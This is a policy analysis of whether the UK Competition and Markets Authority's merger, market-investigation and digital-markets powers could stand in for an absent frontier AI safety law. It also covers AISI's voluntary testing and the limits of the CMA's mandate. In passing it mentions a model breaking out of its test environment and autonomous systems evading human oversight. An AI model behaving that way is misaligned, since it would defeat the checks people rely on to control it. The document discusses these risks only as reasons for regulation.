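# UK competition law as a substitute for frontier AI legislation

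## What gap did the missing frontier AI bill leave?

The United Kingdom has no law written for the most capable artificial intelligence models. Labour promised one before the July 2024 general election but has not introduced it after more than two years in government. Parliament has, however, given the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), stronger powers over the largest technology firms, some of which build such models or finance the companies that do. This raises the question of whether competition law could achieve some of what a frontier AI law would.

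A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and search computer systems for weaknesses, so nobody can list its uses in advance or assign it to a single industry. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

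The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines frontier AI models for the British government, which set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. Its more than 100 technical experts test what models can do in dangerous fields such as hacking, and they test a model before release if its developer agrees. AISI cannot require a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

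Competition law exists to keep firms competing for customers. It forbids rivals from fixing prices or sharing out markets, and dominant firms from using their position to shut others out. It also lets a public authority examine mergers that would leave buyers with too little choice. The harms it covers are the higher prices, worse products and slower improvement that buyers suffer when sellers no longer have to compete.

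The CMA enforces UK competition law and much of consumer protection law. Since January 2025 it has also run the digital markets regime created by the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under this regime, the CMA can give "strategic market status" to a firm with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity, and can then write rules for how the firm behaves in that activity. A Competition Reform Bill would change parts of the wider system.

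### From promise to silence

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, ministers committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording somewhat more tentative than the manifesto's.

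At that point, ministers planned a short, narrow bill. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the draft covered large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, and would have required companies to give their models to AISI for testing. It would have made an existing voluntary practice compulsory and done little else. Ministers then delayed it, partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration and partly because they feared it would put AI companies off Britain. In June 2025 they delayed it again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which the government was then in dispute with the House of Lords.

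The broader bill never came either. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included measures on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but no AI bill. Folding frontier safety into a larger package had tied a fairly simple testing duty to one of the most contested questions in British technology policy, and the duty failed along with the package.

Keir Starmer's government ended within months of that speech, and its plans for testing models before release lapsed with it, the Guardian reported on 18 September 2026. His successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department that had been preparing the legislation. Several ministries now share responsibility for AI. The Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Kanishka Narayan, works from the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet, while a business, innovation, science and trade department and a digital, culture, media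 and sport department handle other parts.

Pressure for a law grew just as the department responsible for it disappeared. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and there were a growing number of reports of AI agents attacking government systems abroad. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October. He asked them if companies should decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or if the law should require it (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*).

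Narayan's answers varied that autumn. Writing to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework" needed to respond and was considering every kind of intervention. At the Labour conference shortly afterwards, he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human control. He said the country lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. So he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

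The copyright argument is weak. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put it to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is not the same as being prohibited from training. Even a strict restriction on training in Britain would not affect models that companies train in California and sell in London.

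The tone had changed by 12 October, when Narayan told an audience at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary." In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he cited the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Four inspectors were a modest start, he said, but they established the principle. He offered this as a reason to value expert institutions such as AISI and not to rely on law alone. The history can also be read as a case for legislation, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave inspectors the right to enter a working mill, and AISI's scientists have no equivalent right.

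### Why voluntary testing leaves a gap

The weakness was visible by May 2024. Leading developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but the institute had failed to get that access from some of them. Rowe records in *MPs on AI* that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

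AISI's current access suggests that relations have since improved. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. In another recent test, AISI found that two OpenAI tools could defeat its hardest hacking exercise in five hours. Nobody outside the companies could produce such a result without their close cooperation, and it is fair evidence that the voluntary system yields valuable information.

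But it yields that information on the developers' terms. Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its own assessment, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. The MPs called AISI's work invaluable but listed what cooperation cannot secure: access to a new model before release, disclosure when something goes wrong, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right of access and weak protection for whistleblowers.

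The last item in the MPs' description of voluntary cooperation goes beyond the 2024 draft. A duty to hand over models would have given AISI its evidence, but the accounts of that draft don't suggest that anyone could have acted on a bad result. Without the bill ministers drafted, Britain lacks a power to compel testing. Compared with what the committee now wants, it also lacks most of the powers that a safety regulator in aviation or medicines normally has, including the power to refuse approval.

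### The cyber bill

One bill in progress, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, does touch on frontier AI. It would update the security duties of organisations that run essential services, such as hospitals and power networks, and of the digital firms they depend on. Those it covers would have to send an initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. In October the government said it would explore using the bill and the wider regime against AI risks, including "loss of control", where an autonomous system evades human oversight. It also wanted a way to identify near misses.

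The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, and the reach of the new clause is in dispute. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a limited power to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the substance left to later regulations and a consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in a hostile account titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. In Smith's reading, these powers would reach AI companies through the bill's category of "critical supplier". If an energy company runs on a particular model, the model's developer may count as a supplier on whom an essential service depends, and so come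 under the bill.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because ministers can take a wide power and announce a modest first use for it. Its limits will be unclear until they write the regulations. If Smith is right about the wording, the clause could become the closest thing Britain has to a legal power over a foreign developer. On her account, however, that power depends on the hospital or data centre that uses the model, and a model still in its developer's laboratory has no such customer. Testing before first release, which was the purpose of the 2024 draft, would fit awkwardly into such a scheme.

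The bill is in its last stages. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### Reynolds says no

Burnham himself has offered only principles. On 1 December, after confirming that a cyberattack that probably used AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, he called for global action and proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and pursuing benefits while reducing risks. Khan (2026) notes in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that principles are not laws, and that the government would not commit to any laws.

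Five days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, settled the question for now. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, although the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called that same week for such testing to become the norm.

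The business secretary's main reason for rejecting an AI law was that Britain relies on models built abroad, and a developer that disliked the law could keep its newest model out of the country. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on the danger that Britain legislated and then "lost access to the frontier models". He added that no country could pass such a law alone, since much of the race is between the United States and China, and that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having players with no rules. Officials have a related worry that AISI might lose its early sight of American systems if a new regulator were set up alongside it.

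Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK, compared with the US. The figure was 11 per cent in the European Union, which has had a comprehensive AI Act since 2024. Developers do hold products back from places with more rules, so the problem Reynolds describes is real. But the British delays happened without any frontier AI law, and the European figure, with one, is four points higher. This suggests that such laws hinder some releases but fall far short of keeping models out altogether. The comparison is not conclusive, because the EU is a much larger market and a company would think harder before abandoning it. A British law might therefore reduce access more than an equally strict European one.

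The claim that no single country could pass such a law is harder to defend. California, a single US state, enacted a statute in 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It could do so because many of the developers are based there. Britain has less leverage over the companies than California and fewer customers than the EU, so Reynolds's point is better read as one about bargaining power than about what Parliament can enact.

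Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He accepts, as his own committee's report does, that Britain cannot regulate most frontier developers in their home countries, but it could regulate their products as it does other imports. A foreign car, for example, must meet British standards wherever it was built. Whether this would work for AI depends on how developers would respond if Britain made testing a condition of sale, which is what Reynolds fears. Neither man has much evidence about that, since no government of Britain's size has tried it.

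The officials' worry about AISI tends to make the voluntary system permanent. The more useful AISI's access becomes, the more a government has to lose by replacing the companies' goodwill with a legal duty, and the companies know this. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

### Where the idea of a substitute comes from

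Without a new law, Britain falls back on the approach that the previous, Conservative government set out in a white paper of March 2023. Ministers decided against both a general AI statute and a new AI regulator. They asked the existing regulators, the CMA among them, to apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
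- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government reasoned that the risks of AI depend on how it is used. A medicines regulator understands diagnostic software and a financial regulator understands credit scoring, and each already has powers over the firms concerned. The principles had no legal force, so a regulator could act on them only as far as its existing statutes allowed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024) endorsed regulation sector by sector, though the committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if this approach fell short.

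Frontier models were hard for existing regulators to cover because they belong to no sector, and some of their dangers arise before anyone has put them to a particular use, for instance when a model under test breaks out of its test environment. The Conservative government acknowledged this in February 2024, when it said that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems would probably need binding requirements eventually. Labour's promised bill was meant to supply those requirements. It was intended to supplement the work of the existing regulators by addressing a class of risk that ministers of both parties thought those regulators were badly placed to handle.

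Without the bill, AI oversight remains with the same regulators. In September 2026 ministers still listed competition law as part of the existing framework for AI, and in December Reynolds again defended oversight by sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

The idea that competition law could substitute for the frontier AI bill is an inference from the government's position, and nobody in government appears to have stated it. Narayan's letter to Byrne refers to existing institutions in general and does not mention the CMA. But if existing regulators are to manage the risks of AI, one of them must have some authority over the companies that build the most powerful models. The CMA is the obvious candidate because its remit spans industries and it can already impose binding rules on a firm as large as Google, which owns one of the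 leading frontier developers outright.

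## What can the CMA legally do to an AI developer?

The CMA's competition powers come from three Acts of Parliament. The Enterprise Act 2002 covers mergers and investigations of whole markets, and the Competition Act 1998 covers abuse of dominance and agreements between firms. The digital markets regime in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 applies to only a few very large companies but gives the CMA much closer control over them. Parliament did not write any of these Acts with frontier AI in mind, so they apply to AI developers as they do to any other business.

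### Merger control

In UK law, a merger happens when two businesses come under common ownership or common control. Under section 26 of the Enterprise Act, an investor may count as controlling a company once it is able "materially to influence the policy" of that company, even without a controlling interest. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control. The second is the ability to control the company's policy in practice, and the third is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. Each move up a level can create a new merger, so the CMA may review the same relationship more than once.

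Material influence, the lowest level of control in UK merger law, matters most for AI because large technology firms have often backed frontier developers with minority stakes and long supply contracts instead of buying them outright. Under its guidance, the CMA presumes that a holding of more than 25 per cent of the votes gives material influence, and it may examine any holding of 15 per cent or more. It also considers board seats and commercial ties. A developer that depends on one investor for most of its computing power could therefore be under that investor's material influence even if the investor's shareholding is fairly small.

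The CMA can review a merger only if the businesses are large enough or have a big enough share of some market. Section 23 of the Act, *Relevant merger situations*, has three alternative tests:

- The business being taken over has UK turnover of more than £100 million.
- The deal creates or increases a share of at least 25 per cent in the supply of some good or service in the UK, and one of the businesses has UK turnover of more than £10 million.
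- One business already has at least 33 per cent of the supply of some good or service and UK turnover of more than £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK.

Parliament added the 33 per cent test in the 2024 Act. It does not require the two businesses to compete with each other, and the other business's link to Britain can be as slight as having some customers there. A search engine that bought a laboratory with almost no revenue could meet the test. The CMA may measure shares by value, quantity, capacity, number of workers or any other criterion it considers appropriate, and it decides which goods or services to group together.

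Once it has jurisdiction, the CMA asks whether the merger has caused, or may be expected to cause, a "substantial lessening of competition" in a UK market, compared with what would probably have happened without the merger. The first phase lasts up to 40 working days. If the CMA finds a realistic prospect of such harm, the case goes to a second phase unless the firms offer a remedy the CMA accepts. In the second phase, which takes 24 weeks and can be extended by eight, an independent panel decides whether harm is more likely than not. If it is, the panel can block the deal, unwind it, order the sale of part of the business or impose conditions on its conduct.

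British firms do not generally have to notify the CMA of a merger. The CMA can open a case on its own initiative, normally up to four months after a completed deal becomes public, and can order the firms to keep their businesses apart while it investigates. A firm that breaks such an order risks a fine of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, plus daily fines of up to 5 per cent of daily turnover, according to Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. These powers apply only when there is a deal, so merger control does not cover a developer that becomes powerful by training better models and winning customers.

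### Market investigations

Under Part 4 of the Enterprise Act, the CMA can open a market investigation even if there has been no deal or breach of the law. It examines the entire market to determine whether any feature of it prevents, restricts or distorts competition. If one does, there is an "adverse effect on competition". The feature may be the market's structure, such as the small number of companies able to supply advanced computing, or the way suppliers or customers behave.

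The CMA usually begins with a market study, which it must finish within 12 months. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect a problem, it can then refer the market for a full investigation of up to 18 months, or 24 in special cases. It normally has another six months to put its remedies in place. A case that went through every stage without extensions would take about three years. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time, so the market under investigation could disappear before a remedy takes effect.

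The remedies are the most drastic in British competition law. The CMA can regulate prices, require firms to deal with rivals on set terms, or order a company to sell part of its business. In 2009 its predecessor, the Competition Commission, ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted, although BAA had broken no law. The CMA could in principle use the same power to make a cloud company sell its stake in an AI developer. It would have to prove that the tie between them harmed competition and that selling the stake was a proportionate remedy.

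The 2024 Act made these remedies easier to adjust. The law firm Ashurst notes that the CMA can now add to an old remedy, and can make firms test different ways of presenting information to consumers before it chooses one. The CMA can also now fine companies up to 5 per cent of turnover for breaking a market investigation order, whereas before it could not fine them at all.

### Abuse of dominance

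Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998 prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position in a way that may affect trade within the UK. A firm is dominant when it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. The CMA must define the market and then show that the firm is dominant in it. Firms with less than 40 per cent of a market are seldom dominant. Dominance itself is lawful. Abuse includes charging unfair prices, refusing to supply a rival without good reason, and making customers who want one product take another as well.

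For example, a dominant cloud provider might refuse computing power to a developer whose models compete with its own. The CMA could open an investigation on reasonable suspicion and impose interim measures if they were needed to prevent significant damage in the meantime. If it found an infringement, it could order the conduct to stop. The statute sets no deadline for a decision, and large cases often take several years. The company may then appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which considers the merits afresh. Few AI developers are dominant in any market yet, so this power is more likely to apply to the firms that supply them or distribute their models.

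The maximum fine is 10 per cent of global turnover, as Pinsent Masons notes, and the CMA can also ask a court to disqualify directors. A cap tied to turnover works badly for a young laboratory that has billions of pounds of investment but no product on sale, because the maximum fine would be zero. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) describes a government proposal to address this problem across competition enforcement by letting the CMA fine firms without turnover up to £300,000, though a well-funded AI developer would hardly notice a fine of that size.

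### Strategic market status

Under the digital markets regime, the CMA can act without a merger or an abuse, but it must first designate the firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular "digital activity". Chapter 2 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* defines a digital activity as providing a service over the internet or providing digital content, whether or not users pay, or anything else a firm does for the purposes of either. Offering a chatbot clearly qualifies, as does offering a model that programmers access over the internet. Training a model that the firm intends to offer online arguably qualifies too.

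The CMA can designate a firm only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **UK link.** The activity has a significant number of UK users, the firm carries on business in the UK in relation to it, or it is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade.
- **Turnover.** The firm's whole corporate group has worldwide turnover of more than £25 billion or UK turnover of more than £1 billion.
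- **Market power.** The firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity.
- **Strategic significance.** The firm has great size or scale in the activity, many other businesses rely on it, it could extend its market power into other activities, or it can substantially influence how other firms behave. Any one of these is enough.

The market power condition is hard to meet in a fast-moving industry because the power must be "entrenched". The CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider the developments it could expect if it did not designate the firm. A high market share today is therefore not enough if rivals are likely to erode it.

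The CMA can start the procedure by publishing a notice once it has reasonable grounds to think it may be able to designate the firm. It must consult the public on its proposed decision and finish within nine months, although it can extend this period in limited circumstances. Missing the deadline counts as a decision not to designate. A designation lasts five years, and the CMA must start a new investigation at least nine months before it ends to decide whether to renew it.

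### Five companies against the conditions

Turnover is simple to assess for the three older companies, because each has at least six times the worldwide threshold of £25 billion (roughly $33 billion at about $1.33 to the pound). Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, Meta had about $200 billion, and Microsoft had about $282 billion in its financial year to June 2025. The CMA counts the turnover of the whole Alphabet group, so Google DeepMind's own sales don't matter.

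It is harder to tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic meet either threshold. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion and Anthropic's was less than half of that, so on those figures neither company reached the worldwide threshold. To reach the UK threshold of £1 billion that year, OpenAI would have needed to make about a tenth of its sales in Britain, a high share for a country of that size. However, a growing company that makes more than 4 per cent of its sales in the UK will cross the UK threshold first.

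OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very quickly in 2026, so a calculation for 2025 may already be out of date. The CMA uses the latest 12 months for which it can estimate turnover, or the 12 months before that if turnover was higher then. AI companies often advertise a different figure, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company whose monthly sales rose steadily from $1 billion to $4 billion over a year could advertise annual revenue of $48 billion, but its turnover for that year would be only about $30 billion, which is still below the threshold. If it kept growing at that rate, it would cross the threshold within a month or two. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to stay too small to designate for much longer.

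Market power depends on the activity. The table gives a rough assessment for each company. The turnover results follow from the figures above, and the other entries are judgements that the CMA would have to test with evidence.

| Company | Turnover condition | Where market power is most plausible | Market power in frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Met | Search and mobile platforms, where the CMA has already designated it | Possible, helped by its reach in search and on phones |
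| Microsoft | Met | Workplace software | Doubtful, though it can distribute models through its software |
| Meta | Met | Social networking and messaging | Weak |
| OpenAI | Not met on 2025 revenue; may be met now | Consumer chatbots | The strongest case among the specialist developers |
| Anthropic | Not met on 2025 revenue; may be met now | Tools for programmers and businesses | Hard to show while business customers can switch |

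The strongest argument for designating OpenAI would be ChatGPT's popularity with the public. People who use one assistant every day build up a history with it, and other businesses may come to depend on it to reach customers. The argument against is that a rival with a better model can win users quickly, and that Google can put its assistant in front of people who already use its search engine or phones. The CMA would have to predict which of these forces will matter more over five years, and that forecast would be difficult to defend in a market where the leading product can change within months.

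The three older firms clearly meet the size requirement, and at least one of them has been designated with SMS. But a designation covers only a particular activity. Google's designation in search lets the CMA make rules about search, but does not by itself let it regulate a Gemini model that Google sells separately to programmers. A leading AI developer can therefore have SMS while most of its AI business remains outside the regime.

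### Rules for a designated firm

Designation itself changes little about how the firm must behave. The main obligations come from conduct requirements, which are rules on how it must act in the designated activity. Under Chapter 3 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can impose them only for fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and only if they are proportionate. Each must also be of a type listed in the Act, and the business secretary can amend that list by regulations that Parliament approves.

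The CMA can require a designated firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle complaints properly, give users clear information, and warn them before making changes that would affect them. It can stop the firm from favouring its own products, using data unfairly, or preventing rival products from working with its own. It can also stop the firm from using its other businesses to strengthen its position in the designated activity. If Google used an AI assistant to protect its position in search, the CMA might be able to impose a rule about the assistant on that ground.

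The CMA can impose these rules fairly quickly. It may consult on a conduct requirement while consulting on the designation, so a rule can follow soon after the nine-month investigation ends. If it later suspects a breach, it has six months to investigate. It must close the case if the firm shows that its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm to competition, that those benefits were impossible without the conduct, and that the conduct meets further tests such as proportionality. If it finds a breach, it can order the firm to stop the conduct, prevent a repeat and repair the damage. It can also make an interim order during the investigation, including one to protect the public interest, but only for a suspected breach of an existing rule.

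If a designated firm breaks an order to agree fair payment terms with another business, and nothing else will solve the problem in a reasonable time, the CMA can ask each side for a final offer. It must then normally choose one of the two. This encourages both sides to make moderate offers, because an extreme offer risks losing to a moderate one.

The CMA can address deeper problems through a pro-competition intervention. It must show that something connected with the designated activity is having an adverse effect on competition, the same kind of harm as in a market investigation. It has nine months to investigate and normally four more to make an order. The order may govern the firm's conduct in the designated activity "or otherwise", and it can contain the same measures as a market investigation order, including the sale of a business. The CMA can test a measure on some of the firm's users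 before making it permanent. The process from the first designation notice to a final order would take about 22 months if each stage took its full time and began as soon as the previous one ended.

Unlike other companies, designated firms must also report some share purchases to the CMA in advance. The duty applies when a purchase would take their holding in a company with UK activities or customers to 15 per cent, or above 25 or 50 per cent, and they would have paid at least £25 million in total for the stake. They cannot complete the purchase until five working days after the CMA has checked and accepted the report. Payment can take any form, so a firm that received shares in an AI developer in return for computing credits would have to count the value of the credits. Hiring a laboratory's staff and licensing its models without acquiring shares would not trigger the duty, although the CMA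 might still be able to review the deal under ordinary merger control.

### Demanding information and tests

Chapter 6 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* contains the CMA powers that most resemble a safety regulator's. Under section 69, the CMA can send any person, whether designated or not, an "information notice" that requires them to hand over existing documents or create new information. A notice may also require a company to change how it normally treats some users, or to carry out a specified demonstration or test.

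The CMA could, for example, require a search company to run a set of queries through its AI system and report how often the answers favoured its own services. This power is legally stronger than any that AISI has, because the company cannot refuse without a reasonable excuse. But the information must be relevant to one of the CMA's functions under the digital markets regime. Whether a test for dangerous capabilities could ever meet that condition depends on the purposes for which the CMA may act.

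The CMA can send a notice to a company it hasn't designated, asking for information to help it decide whether to use its powers. It could therefore question OpenAI or Anthropic while considering whether to open a case. CMA staff can also demand access to premises, equipment, services and people to watch a test, but only if the firm is designated or under investigation for a breach, and has failed to comply with a notice or to assist an appointed expert. During a breach investigation, they can enter premises, by force if they have a warrant.

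The CMA can also appoint an outside expert, called a "skilled person", to report on a firm that it has designated, is considering designating, or is investigating for a breach, and it can make the firm pay. The firm must give the expert the help they reasonably need, including access to its systems. The Act requires only that the expert have the necessary skills, so the CMA could choose a specialist in evaluating AI models, as long as the report served a competition purpose. That would partly make up for the CMA lacking AISI's technical staff.

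### Penalties

Under section 86 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its group's worldwide turnover for breaking the substantive rules. That would be about $40 billion for Alphabet, based on its 2025 revenue. If a firm disobeys an order, the CMA can add up to 5 per cent of daily turnover for each day the firm continues to disobey, or around $55 million a day for Alphabet. The CMA can impose only a single fixed fine for breaking a conduct requirement, but it can then issue an enforcement order and impose daily fines if the firm ignores the order.

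Refusing to provide information carries a lower maximum fine, which Cleary Gottlieb's *DMCC fines and penalties summary table* gives as 1 per cent of global turnover, and the CMA can add daily fines. The CMA can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its response to an information notice, and can fine that manager up to £30,000 for failing without reasonable excuse to prevent a breach. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the CMA false information, or destroys evidence it has demanded, commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

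Anyone who suffers a loss because a designated firm broke a conduct requirement can also sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction. For example, an app developer that lost sales to unfair treatment would have an obvious claim. Fines and lawsuits give the regime real force, at least against companies that earn a lot of money. However, the CMA can fine less than the maximum, and it must set each penalty by reference to a published policy that ministers have approved.

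### Companies based abroad

The CMA can use all of these powers against companies headquartered outside Britain. Its power to review mergers depends on UK sales, shares of UK supply and links to the UK. The ban on abuse covers conduct that may affect trade within the UK. For SMS, having a significant number of British users is a sufficient connection, so a service with millions of them would meet this requirement even if its owner had no office in the country.

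The CMA can demand documents from abroad. BMW and Volkswagen challenged its right to use the Competition Act to get information from their German parent companies, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the CMA in January 2024. Parliament then wrote the power into the 2024 Act. According to McQuail, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the CMA can now send notices to people and companies overseas if they are under a competition investigation, are party to a merger or have a broadly defined "UK connection".

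In a digital markets case, a firm must produce the information the CMA requires even if it is stored overseas. But the CMA cannot enter premises abroad, demand access to equipment there, or compel someone outside the UK to attend an interview. It could therefore inspect Google DeepMind's offices in London but not the American data centres where OpenAI and Anthropic train their models. If a designated firm ignores a notice, the CMA can still require it to provide remote access to a service that runs overseas.

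Collecting a fine could also be difficult if a company had few assets in Britain and defied the CMA. The large technology firms have good reason to comply because they have offices, staff and customers there. A smaller foreign developer might prefer to withdraw its product. Competition law carries the same danger that Reynolds raised about a frontier AI law.

### The Competition Reform Bill

The government wants to make competition decisions faster and more predictable as part of its plan for economic growth. In January 2025 it unexpectedly replaced the CMA's chair, a move that Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026) treats as a clear message to the authority. The Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* (2026) consulted on changes to the law from 20 January to 31 March 2026, and the King's Speech on 13 May included a Competition Reform Bill.

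The biggest proposed change is to who makes the decisions. Independent panels currently decide second-phase mergers and market investigations, and the CMA's senior leaders, who answer to Parliament for its performance, cannot sit on them. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* describes a plan to replace the panels with committees of the CMA's board, as in the digital markets regime. The CMA supports most of the proposals. It wants at least half of each committee to be non-executives or outside experts, according to Gordons' *CMA Responds to DBT's Consultation on Refining the UK's Competition Regime* (2026).

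Ministers argue that this would make important decisions more accountable. Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* points out that it would also weaken the current check, in which people who had no part in the first assessment take a fresh look at the case. The CMA's leadership would have more say over whether to block a large AI deal. Ministers might also have more indirect influence, since they appoint the board and have already replaced one chair over concerns about growth.

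The bill may also change which deals the CMA can review. The consultation proposed tighter definitions of material influence and of the share of supply test, to give investors more certainty. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Compete Overhaul* objects that even the proposed definitions are too broad and could discourage investment in start-ups. Narrowing the definition of material influence would matter for AI because many ties between large technology firms and frontier developers fall short of outright control. The government also proposed merging market studies and market investigations into a single review, which should shorten the three-year process.

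The bill does not appear to have been introduced by early December 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) left its final details dependent on the consultation, and in July ministers opened another consultation, on enforcement of the Competition Act, that ran until 25 September. The main proposals concern mergers, market investigations and Competition Act cases, so they would leave the SMS conditions and the power to demand tests largely unchanged.

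## Does the CMA's mandate let it act on safety?

The CMA can use its other powers, such as its power to order tests, only for the purposes Parliament has given it, so what it could do about AI safety depends on those purposes.

The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* created the CMA and sets out its main duty in section 25. The CMA "must seek to promote competition", in the UK and abroad, "for the benefit of consumers". Because it must benefit consumers by promoting competition, the duty does not cover everything that would be good for them. A rule that made AI models safer but had no effect on competition would fall outside it. Parliament has since added a subsection to section 25 about the need to act quickly, but nothing about safety.

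According to the official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, this duty does not confine the CMA to actions that promote competition, and it does not constrain the CMA's consumer functions. Consumer law is meant to protect people from unfair treatment by the businesses they buy from. The CMA could therefore look for authority over AI safety in either competition law or consumer law.

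### Rules for the benefit of users

A conduct requirement, the kind of rule the CMA can write for a designated firm, must serve at least one of three objectives. *Digital Markets*, the part of the 2024 Act that created the regime, defines them as follows:

- Fair dealing means that users are "treated fairly" and can deal with the firm "on reasonable terms".
- Open choices means that users can "choose freely and easily" between the firm's services and those of other firms.
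- Trust and transparency means that users have the information they need to understand the firm's services and make "properly informed decisions" about them.

All three objectives protect "users or potential users" of the designated activity. A business that builds a product on an AI model is a user, and so is a person who chats with the model. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and the hospital has to close, its patients are not users, at least not as patients.

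Before the CMA imposes a conduct requirement, the Act says it must also consider how the requirement would benefit consumers, directly or indirectly. This duty does not add a fourth objective, so the requirement must still serve one of the existing three. One could argue that preventing a catastrophe benefits consumers, since everyone is a consumer of something, but that benefit would not be enough on its own to justify a requirement.

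A conduct requirement must also belong to one of the 13 types listed in section 20 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Eight of them stop a firm from doing something, such as discriminating between users or pushing customers to take a second product, and have little to do with safety. The other five require a firm to do something, and each could help somewhat with safety.

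| What the CMA may require | Possible use for AI safety | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and reasonable terms | Stop a developer from making users bear every loss its AI agent causes | Concerns the contract and leaves the model as it is |
| Effective handling of complaints | Make a developer respond to users who report dangerous behaviour | Helps only after something has gone wrong |
| Clear, relevant and accurate information | Make a developer tell users about known dangers | The developer can disclose a danger without fixing it |
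| Explanation and notice of important changes | Warn businesses before a developer alters a model they rely on | The developer can still make the change |
| Options and default settings that users can understand | Help users decide how much an AI agent may do without asking | Leaves the decision to the user |

None of the 13 types of conduct requirement allows the CMA to set a minimum safety standard for a model or forbid its release. The business secretary could amend the list in section 20 to add a requirement to pass a safety test, but the test would still have to serve one of the three objectives in section 19: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The power to amend does not cover section 19, so ministers would need a new Act to give conduct requirements a general safety purpose.

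### Why the CMA cannot borrow its powers for safety

Public law prevents a regulator from using a power for a purpose that Parliament did not intend, even a good one. The leading case is *R v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries ex p. Padfield* (1968), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Dairy farmers in south-east England had complained about the prices they received under a national milk marketing scheme. The minister had discretion to send such complaints to a committee of investigation, but he refused. The Lords ruled that his reasons for refusing were unlawful. Lord Reid held that Parliament gives a discretion so that its holder will use it "to promote the policy and objects of the Act" (quoted in Dobson, *Threads of Steel*).

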